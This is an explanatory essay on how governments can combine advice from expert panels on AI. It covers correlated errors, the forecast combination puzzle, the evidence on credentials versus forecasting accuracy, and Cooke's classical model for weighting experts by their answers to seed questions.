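Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide more information than 60 whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the limits on what dependent sources can contribute "tend to be remarkably low".

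*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the formula on nine language models acting as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and five were equivalent to nearly 2. On two of the three datasets, the best single model beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The correlation on a panel of human advisers could be higher or lower. AI experts have their own reasons to make similar errors, such as relying on the same published tests.

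The formula also assumes that the experts share no bias. If every member of a panel overestimates by 5, the average will also be 5 too high, however many members there are. Real panels also do not have the same correlation between every pair of members. Three members from one laboratory may agree closely with each other and much less with everyone else, in which case a simple average counts the laboratory's view three times.

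The equivalent number of experts can also mislead an official about majority votes, such as those that the EU panel takes on qualified alerts. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a group whose members all copy one opinion some of the time and otherwise decide independently. Suppose each of 60 members is right 70% of the time and they all copy one opinion on 30% of questions. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.3, which makes the group equivalent to about three independent experts. A majority of three independent experts would be right only 78% of the time. The majority of the 60 is right about 70% of the time when they copy and nearly always when they don't, or about 91% of the time overall. Nearly all of the group's errors are on the questions where everyone copies the same opinion, and the official may not be able to tell which questions those are.

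Shared information causes a further problem, even if every expert uses it correctly. Wallis, building on work by Granger, assumes that each forecaster has some public information and some that nobody else has. Suppose public information points to 100 AI incidents next year, and three advisers have separate private reasons to add 3, 6 and 9. Their estimates are 103, 106 and 109, which average 106. But someone who knew all three reasons would add 3, 6 and 9 to 100 and estimate 118. The simple average counts the public information in full but only a third of each private adjustment. An official who knew the public forecast could correct this by adding the three estimates and subtracting 100 twice.

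In practice the gain may be modest. Wallis cites a study by Crowe (2010) of economic growth forecasts in 38 countries, in which this kind of correction would have reduced the typical error by about 5% in 2007 and 2008. Competition between forecasters can have a similar effect, according to Wang and colleagues. When a contest has a single winner, forecasters do best by exaggerating their private information, which makes the simple average more accurate.

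### The best weights for two experts

If one expert is more accurate than another, it seems natural to give that expert more weight. For two unbiased experts whose errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the weight on the first that minimises the variance of the combined error is

w = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂),

and the second expert gets 1 − w. If the experts are equally accurate, w is one half, whatever the correlation. If their errors are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the expert's variance. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the weights are then 4/5 and 1/5, and the combined variance is 0.8, compared with 1 for the better expert alone.

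If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the better expert's weight becomes (4 − 1.2)/(5 − 2.4), or 1.08, and the weaker expert's becomes −0.08. The negative weight makes sense because when the better expert is too high by 1, the weaker one is too high by 1.2 on average. If the better expert says 10 and the weaker one says 13, both are probably too high, and the best combined estimate is about 9.8. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that the weaker expert's weight is negative whenever the correlation is greater than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger one, which is 0.5 here.

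The negative weight cuts the variance only from 1 to 0.98, so an official would lose almost nothing by ignoring the weaker expert. Equal weights, however, would raise the variance to 1.85. A government would also find it hard to explain to an adviser that their opinion counted negatively, and an adviser who knew this could move the result by misreporting.

The same method works for larger panels, but it requires the variance of each expert's errors and the correlation between each pair of experts' errors. For the EU's 60-member panel, that means 60 variances and 1,770 correlations. Equal weights are optimal if all the variances are equal and all the correlations are equal.

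### Why equal weights often win

An official has to estimate these variances and correlations from past answers. Researchers have repeatedly found that a simple average does at least as well as the theoretically optimal weights calculated from such estimates. James Stock and Mark Watson named this finding the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from a limited sample. Claeskens and colleagues give the theory behind this. They point out that the usual proof that the optimal weights are best treats them as fixed, whereas weights estimated from data are themselves uncertain. In the simplest case, where the estimated weight is right on average and unrelated to the new forecasts, this uncertainty adds the following to the variance of the combined forecast:

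variance of the estimated weight × variance of the difference between the two forecasts.

Using a weight of one half instead of the best weight also increases the expected squared error, by the squared distance between the two weights multiplied by the same variance of the difference. So estimating the weight is worthwhile only if the estimate is typically closer to the best weight than one half is.

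For example, take two experts with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.6. The best weight on the first is 0.72, which is 0.22 above an equal weight of 0.5. A standard large-sample approximation gives the estimated weight a typical error of 0.96 divided by the square root of the number of past questions. With ten questions, this is 0.30, so equal weights do better. The official would need about 20 questions for the estimated weights to do as well as equal weights. Even the exact best weight would reduce the variance by only 5%, from 0.97 to 0.92. For a panel of 60 with fewer than 60 past questions, the calculation has no single answer, because many different sets of weights fit the past equally well.

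Claeskens and colleagues also ran a simulation that estimated weights from 30 observations, repeated a million times for each setting. Compared with equal weights, estimated optimal weights raised the variance by 3–4% when the two forecasts were about equally accurate, and lowered it by up to about 15% when one was much better. Smith and Wallis support a simpler method, which ignores correlations and weights each forecast only by its past accuracy. In the simulation, this method raised the variance only slightly when the forecasts were similar, and achieved most of the reduction when one was much better.

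Equal weights have also done well with real experts. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Few beat the simple average for economic growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

However, a failure to beat equal weights does not prove that equal weights are best. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual statistical tests are too weak to detect real differences. In one simulation with two forecasts, the best weight was 0.25 rather than 0.5, yet with fewer than 1,000 observations the tests detected the advantage over equal weights less than half the time. An AI panel will never have 1,000 scored forecasts on comparable questions, so it could not tell from its own record whether unequal weights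 would be better.

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that researchers often remove poor forecasts before they compare methods, which makes the simple average look more robust than it is. Adding a poor or redundant forecast can make the simple average perform much worse. Qian and colleagues also suspect that researchers pay less attention to cases in which the simple average fails. Equal weighting is therefore a sensible default for a government panel whose members are all competent, but it does not protect against a bad appointment.

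Wang and colleagues recommend equal weights when past data are scarce or the relationship between past and future may have shifted. Both are likely with frontier AI, where an expert who judged one generation of models well may misjudge the next. An official who wants unequal weights needs evidence of a clear and lasting difference in accuracy between experts. Officials can look for this by scoring experts on seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will.

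### When members hear each other first

Members of a panel usually talk before they answer. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) showing that when people can see each other's predictions, the predictions become more positively correlated and the group can become less accurate.

Suppose the errors of ten members have a correlation of 0.1 before they talk and 0.5 afterwards. The variance of their average rises from 0.19 to 0.55 times the variance of a single member's error. The discussion therefore improves the average only if it also reduces each member's own variance by more than about 65%. That is possible if members learn a lot from each other, but not if they mostly defer to the most senior member.

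If the three advisers who said 8, 14 and 20 compromise on 14, their average squared error falls from 33 to 9. Each seems more reliable, but the panel's average is still 14, so its answer has not improved. The official has also lost a sign of how uncertain they were. If the third adviser is the most forceful and persuades the others to say 20, the squared error rises to 81. But if the first adviser has evidence that persuades the third to say 11, the panel's average becomes 11, which is correct.

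High correlation after a discussion is therefore not always bad. If the three advisers with private reasons to expect more incidents had explained them to each other, all three might have said 118. Their errors would then be perfectly correlated, but their shared answer would use more evidence than the average of their separate estimates. An official who sees only the final agreement cannot tell whether the advisers shared evidence or deferred to one another. It would be easier to tell if each adviser wrote down an estimate before and after the discussion, with reasons for any change.

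## Do credentials, experience and field knowledge predict accuracy?

The EU and UN panels choose members mainly for their credentials and reputation. Researchers outside AI have compared such signs of expertise with experts' accuracy. They found that people who know little about a subject usually do much worse than people who know it fairly well. But among people who know it fairly well, qualifications, experience and reputation are weak guides to who will be right.

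### Twenty years of political forecasts

The best-known test is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years and scored more than 82,000 of their predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. The questions covered topics both inside and outside each expert's field. Experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, according to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain ground at the next election.

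Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that his major finding was that experts were seriously overconfident. Credentials made almost no difference to accuracy. Swedroe writes in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs* that doctorates, long experience, a background in policy and access to classified information hardly mattered. The most famous experts, however, made the worst forecasts.

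Overconfidence may explain part of this. In Tetlock's research, the experts who more often advised policymakers and spoke to the media were more overconfident, according to Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter's *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Tetlock thinks the causation may run both ways, since confident people are more quotable and may seek more attention. A government that appoints people because they have advised governments before may therefore be selecting for overconfidence.

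Tetlock found that style of thinking was a better guide to accuracy. The experts he called foxes, who knew many small things and accepted ambiguity, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who applied one formula to many problems. On the questionnaire that separated them, according to the economist John Kay, hedgehogs agreed that people who cannot make up their minds are annoying to listen to, while foxes said they could usually see how both sides of a conflict might be right. A candidate for a government panel could easily guess which answers would impress, so an official would probably learn more from the candidate's earlier writing.

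Tetlock's study is evidence that deep specialisation adds little to a good general knowledge of politics. It does not show that experts are no better than amateurs, though people often cite it as proof of that. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, reports from a check of Tetlock's book that the "dilettantes" who matched the specialists in the main comparison were themselves experts with doctorates, answering questions outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

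### Experts whom their colleagues rate highly

Goldman counted appraisals by peers among the evidence available to a novice. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested such appraisals at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 experts in medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields. Participants briefly described their training and experience. Each then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well everyone present, including themselves, would do on test questions. They answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed the answers and answered again. The organisers already knew the answers from sources such as unpublished experiments, so the test measured estimation rather than forecasting.

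The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. In each workshop, people's self-ratings correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even where most had just met and had heard only a one-minute introduction. Colleagues' ratings also correlated with years of experience, at between 0.49 and 0.84.

To measure accuracy, Burgman and colleagues put all the answers to a question on a common scale and took the logarithm of the ratio between each answer and the truth, so that one wild guess would not dominate a person's score. They then compared each person's average error with how highly their colleagues rated them. A negative correlation means highly rated people tended to make smaller errors. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, and none was statistically significant.

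But the groups were small. In a group of 20, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and one workshop's correlation fell just short of that. The average correlation across the six workshops, weighted by size, was about −0.18 in both rounds. If that is the true figure, colleagues' ratings explain about 3% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little to justify giving a highly rated expert much more weight.

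Burgman and colleagues conclude that experience and qualifications are also poor guides to accuracy, but their evidence on experience is indirect because they publish correlations with accuracy only for peer ratings. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* directly compares such characteristics with the performance of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age, employer and previous work as an adviser on the reef made no clear difference. There was some evidence that the 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not.

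Discussion improved average accuracy in all six of Burgman's workshops. After discussion, the group's average answer was about as good as the highest-rated person's, and often much better. In one workshop the highest-rated person did slightly better than the group, but nobody could have known beforehand which workshop that would be.

### Specialists and the public on Covid-19

Field knowledge made a large difference to accuracy in a survey that Recchia and colleagues ran in April 2020. They asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and virologists, and 2,086 members of the public, to predict four figures for the end of that year. They looked separately at the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

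| Median prediction | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |

The experts came closest on every question. (The last three outcomes are estimates based on fatality rates from Imperial College London.) Their lead was small on deaths and large on fatality rates. Recchia and colleagues suggest this may be because the experts had already seen early estimates of the fatality rate.

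The experts were still overconfident. For each answer, participants gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. If they had been well calibrated, their ranges would have contained three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, compared with 0.7 for the most numerate quarter of the public and 0.5 for the public as a whole.

Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media and gave them little incentive to be accurate, so members of an official committee might do better. But specialists who model epidemics for a living also made large errors. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of such specialists in the United States. Recchia and colleagues report that 18 of these specialists predicted in mid-March 2020 how many cases the country would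 have recorded by 29 March. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500, but the count was 139,061. Their range for total American deaths in 2020, 195,000 to 1.2 million, did contain the official figure of about 380,000, but it was so wide that it would have been little help in planning hospital capacity.

### Generalist forecasters and intelligence analysts

Tetlock's next project suggested that some people without specialist training forecast very well. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a four-year tournament in which five research teams competed to predict world events. Intelligence officials chose the questions, which ranged from the price of oil to clashes in the East China Sea, and IARPA judged the teams by their Brier scores. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of forecasters and won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), its best method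 of combining their forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

Each year the project gave the title "superforecaster" to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and put them in teams with each other. Their accuracy improved the next year, whereas it would have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Working in these teams may have contributed to the improvement.

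In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. In this literature, "30% better" seems to mean a Brier score 30% lower, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This is a smaller difference than it sounds, because someone who always gave 80% to events that happened could achieve it by giving them 83% instead.

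The study usually cited for the claim, by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, compared answers to 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The Good Judgment Project's score was 34.7% better than the analysts', but the two groups pooled their answers differently. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. The project combined its forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to forecasters with good records, relevant expertise and suitable psychological test results. The algorithm then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1, which can help when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence.

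Arb's review argues that the algorithm accounts for part of the gap. The project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they traded in a market of their own, and the simple average of their forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein and colleagues did not apply the algorithm to the analysts' individual forecasts, so nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained. They also chose the algorithm afterwards because it had scored best, though several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

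The comparison also did not isolate the superforecasters, because the algorithm used forecasts from ordinary participants as well. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge this and say there are no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Their admission is more persuasive because they work for Good Judgment, which sells the project's approach and would benefit from a stronger claim. They do have indirect evidence for the superforecasters, who did about as well as the algorithm when they traded in their own market the following year.

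The analysts may also not have been experts on what they were forecasting. In a comment on Arb's review, Christian Ruhl points out that analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the rouble. The study shows that a large group of volunteers can beat professionals who have secret information if someone combines the volunteers' forecasts well, but not that an official should replace a specialist with a superforecaster.

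Arb found surprisingly few studies that directly compare forecasters with experts in the field. In the study it considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished extension of that study, a crowd of forecasters had an advantage of about 3% over a crowd of health professionals.

### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuition, while Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuition worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that professionals develop reliable judgement only if their situation contains regular patterns that signal what will happen, and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those patterns.

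Fire commanders meet both conditions, because burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse and the commander soon sees what happens. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition, since Kahneman and Klein think large historical developments are too complex to predict, and feedback on such forecasts comes late and is often ambiguous. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions were usually right because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands.

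A person may meet the conditions for skill in one part of a job but not in another. James Shanteau's 1992 review found skill in chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges, and poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. Auditors may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule.

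Years of experience help predict an expert's accuracy only if the work gave useful feedback. An engineer who tests AI models every week soon finds out whether a guess about the next test was right. Someone who has spent 20 years predicting AI's effect on society may have had very few predictions confirmed or refuted.

Confidence is also an unreliable guide to accuracy, as Kahneman found when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After field tests and an interview, he felt sure how each candidate would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Officials who interview candidates for a panel could be similarly overconfident in their judgments.

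Where patterns are weak, simple formulas often do better than people because they apply the same rule every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63, professionals did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. The evidence on infectious disease is less one-sided. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two studies of Covid-19 in which people predicted cases better than models did, but deaths worse. An official can compare an expert's forecasts with those from a simple rule, such as assuming that a recent trend will continue. If the expert's forecasts are no more accurate, there is little reason to prefer them.

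### Whether accuracy carries over between fields

The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters did well on questions about many countries and subjects, so some of their skill must have been general. In Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, the project's researchers list inductive reasoning, open-mindedness and a tendency to look for evidence against one's own views. These qualities helped most in people who also knew about politics. Training in probability also improved accuracy, and teams did about 10% better than individuals, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

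All these questions were about world events and would be settled fairly soon, so the results do not show that a good political forecaster could predict the outcome of a chemistry experiment. Even within one profession, accuracy on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail.

Good habits, such as looking for contrary evidence and giving wide enough ranges, probably carry over between fields better than facts do. In the Covid-19 survey, even the most numerate members of the public lacked the facts and overestimated the British fatality rate by a factor of 2.5, an error specialists could easily have corrected. Field knowledge should therefore help most when specialists know something relevant that others cannot easily look up, and least when the answer depends on a mixture of politics, economics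 and chance that no single field covers. Arb suggests, with only 40% confidence, that specialists may have a larger advantage in machine learning, because predicting what a new system will be able to do requires some understanding of how it works. This can be tested directly against the record of forecasts about AI.

Asking people how expert they are does not help to find good forecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) looked for early signs of consistent accuracy. Arb's Misha Yagudin quotes a passage from its conclusion that recommends judging people by intelligence tests and by how they update their forecasts. Comparing each person's forecasts with the group's consensus worked best. An official can do this before any outcome is known, but it could penalise a member who has noticed something the others missed.

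### What forecasting tests leave out

Besides predicting events, experts diagnose problems, explain their causes and notice which questions need asking. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and found a set of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses. Scoring the nurses' judgements would have shown that they were accurate, but not which signs they relied on.

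Explanations also matter to governments because officials cannot decide what to do from a forecast alone. A government given a well-calibrated forecast of a 5% chance of a serious AI incident still would not know whether better security, more testing or a delay would prevent it.

Some tests also undervalue experts who admit when they don't know. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, people tried to tell from pictures whether two bumblebees belonged to the same species. The more experienced participants answered "don't know" more often and made fewer mistakes. They also seem to have given fewer correct answers, although that could be chance. Counting only correct answers would have made them look worse than the less experienced participants. Probability forecasts avoid this problem because an unsure expert can say 50%.

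However, experts can use such objections to avoid being tested. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the intelligence community resisted measurement and preferred critical review by colleagues. When Tetlock's experts were wrong, they often said that they had nearly been right, or that they had made the safer mistake. Collins observes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they rarely made the same excuses for others. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for these defences, but the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

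Officials can test much of this other work too. A blood test eventually shows whether a nurse's diagnosis was right, and an explanation of how a system works usually implies a prediction about what it will do next. Framing, or deciding which questions to ask, is harder to score. In the IARPA tournament, officials chose the questions in advance, and forecasters got no credit for pointing out that a different one mattered more. Kahneman and Klein treat the ability to recognise an unusual situation as a mark of real expertise. A panel of superforecasters with no specialists might give accurate probabilities but fail to notice that officials should be asking different questions.

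Good explanations don't necessarily make their readers better forecasters either. Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018) compared written intelligence reports with the analysts' prediction market and found that, on average, reading the reports did not make readers' own forecasts more accurate. David Mandel replied in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) that the comparison might favour the market, because its members had volunteered to forecast and got clear feedback.

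Part of the difficulty was that the reports expressed uncertainty in words, so readers had to translate phrases such as "a fair chance" into probabilities before anyone could score them. According to Mandel's figures, which Arb cites, the average Brier scores of these translations ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, depending on who did the translating. A panel therefore has to state its own probabilities if it wants its judgements to be tested, or even understood in the same way by two ministers.

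## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Credentials and reputation are weak guides to accuracy, so an official who wants to give some experts more weight than others has to test them. The best-developed method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. The organisers ask experts test questions from their own field, called seed questions, and weight each expert's judgements on the real questions by how well that expert did on the seed questions.

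Public bodies have used the method for decades. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that the method supported decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and that the World Health Organization used it to study food-borne diseases.

### The calibration score

For each seed question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one (the median) and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. One real question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw American ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

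The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to a long list of questions will fall into the four ranges in about those proportions. The organisers work out the actual proportions, s₁ to s₄, and measure the mismatch. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula, which for N questions is

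T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)].

An empty range adds nothing to the sum. T is zero when the proportions match exactly, and it is larger the more they differ. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. This probability comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only an approximation when there are few questions.

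Suppose four experts each answer ten questions.

| Expert | Answers below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 13.9 | 0.003 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

For A, the two outer ranges each contribute 0.1 × ln 2 and the two inner ranges each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45). The sum is 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. No expert can score higher than A on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer range.

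B is badly overconfident, since B's ranges should have contained nine of the ten correct answers but contained only four. C's ranges contained nine, but every correct answer was above C's median, so C consistently guesses too low. D's ranges may be a little too wide, but ten questions are too few to tell.

### The information score and the cut-off

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The method therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the organisers find the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. If p is the probability of one of an expert's four ranges and r is the fraction of the interval that range covers, the score for the question is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the four ranges. The expert's information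 score is the average of these scores over all the questions.

For example, if the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

But narrow ranges cannot make up for bad calibration. If A's information score were 0.23 and B's were 1.15, the products of their calibration and information scores would be 0.19 and 0.002, and A would get 99% of the weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that calibration scores typically vary by a factor of 10,000 in a panel of five experts who answer ten questions. Information scores vary much less.

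Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers score the pooled judgement as if it came from one more expert, and choose the cut-off that gives the pool the best combined score on the seed questions. This cut-off can exclude nearly everyone. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the most often used version of the method gave the same scores as the single best expert. A government that convened 14 specialists might have trouble explaining to 13 of them why their answers got no weight.

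The pool is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, not of the values they gave. Cooke and colleagues explain the difference with two experts, one 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1 and the other 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging their values gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely, whereas averaging their distributions spreads the probability over both ranges. On the beef question, the 48 experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to the true answer of 200, even with equal weights.

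### Comparisons with equal weights

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies that organisations such as the British government and the European Commission paid for between 2006 and 2015. Performance weights got the better combined score in 32 of them. But the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, so an expert who was merely lucky on those questions would have raised the performance-weighted score.

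Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method would do on other questions. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen raised. The ideal test would use the questions the panel was convened to answer, but organisers usually consult experts because nobody can observe the answers. Researchers therefore hold back some of the seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and score the pool on those held back.

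The early results were mixed. Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine. Chance alone would produce nine or more about 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke say that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those Cooke had published for the same studies.

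Testing performance weights by holding back one question at a time is also biased against them. Colson and Cooke give the example of two experts predicting coin tosses. One gives heads a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they should get equal weights, which give a pooled probability of 50%. If the tester holds back one of the tails, five heads and four tails remain, and the expert who expected heads gets four times the weight of the other. The pool then gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens whichever toss is held back, because removing a question always raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong.

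Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the pool on the other 20%, for every possible way of dividing them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Their combined score was on average 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set the weights and score the pool. In one study, labelled San Diego, performance weights did better than equal weights on the questions that set them but worse on the held-back questions, however Colson and Cooke divided them.

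The result also depends on how many questions set the weights. When Colson and Cooke used only 20–40% of the questions, performance weights led in 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which could easily be luck. They argue that so few questions cannot identify the good experts. This defence is fair, but it also implies that the method may not work for officials who have only a handful of seed questions.

Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights on the held-back questions in 42 of the studies because their pools were more informative. A pool with twice the information score has ranges about half as wide. But equal weights were better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43 for performance weights. Equal weights may therefore suit an official who mainly wants to avoid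 being surprised, and performance weights may suit one who cannot act on a very wide range.

An official who wants a single best estimate may gain more from asking experts for ranges than from weighting the experts. Cooke and colleagues compared three estimates on 570 seed questions. The typical error of a simple average of the experts' medians was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement came from averaging distributions instead of medians. The equally weighted pool's typical error was only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's. Even that difference probably exaggerates the benefit of the weights, because Cooke and colleagues don't describe holding back any questions for this comparison.

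### Whether the differences between experts are real

About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so most specialists give ranges that are badly wrong. To test whether experts differed from one another only by chance, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times, randomly assigning the real answers to each question to imaginary experts. If the differences were just noise, the real panel's average calibration score would have been in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20 of them.

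This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one set of questions. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. They also argue that if luck does not explain the differences, equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights. This doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill while the test is too short to measure the differences well. Errors in the weights can then reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it, as in the forecast combination puzzle.

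The weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three of the questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot validate the weights in a particular study.

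Clemen also asked, according to the paper's abstract, whether the method encourages experts to answer each question honestly. Judging by the formula for T, it may not. The calibration score depends only on how many answers fall in each range, so an expert like D, whose middle ranges contained all ten, could have raised a score of 0.55 to at least 0.7 by giving absurdly high values for one question and absurdly low values for another. Colson and Cooke reply that honesty benefits experts in the long run, but a test of ten questions is short.

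Weighting experts by reputation appears to do worse than weighting them by their answers to test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a study by Cooke in which the classical model outperformed weights based on how often a panel's experts cited one another's papers.

Structured discussion is a stronger competitor to the classical model. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts write down their own estimates, see everyone else's, and discuss the evidence. They then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the classical model and with equal weights at a 2019 session to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF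 did best. The comparison covers only one session, but it is useful because Cooke or his co-authors produced much of the evidence for the classical model.

### Seed questions with a common cause

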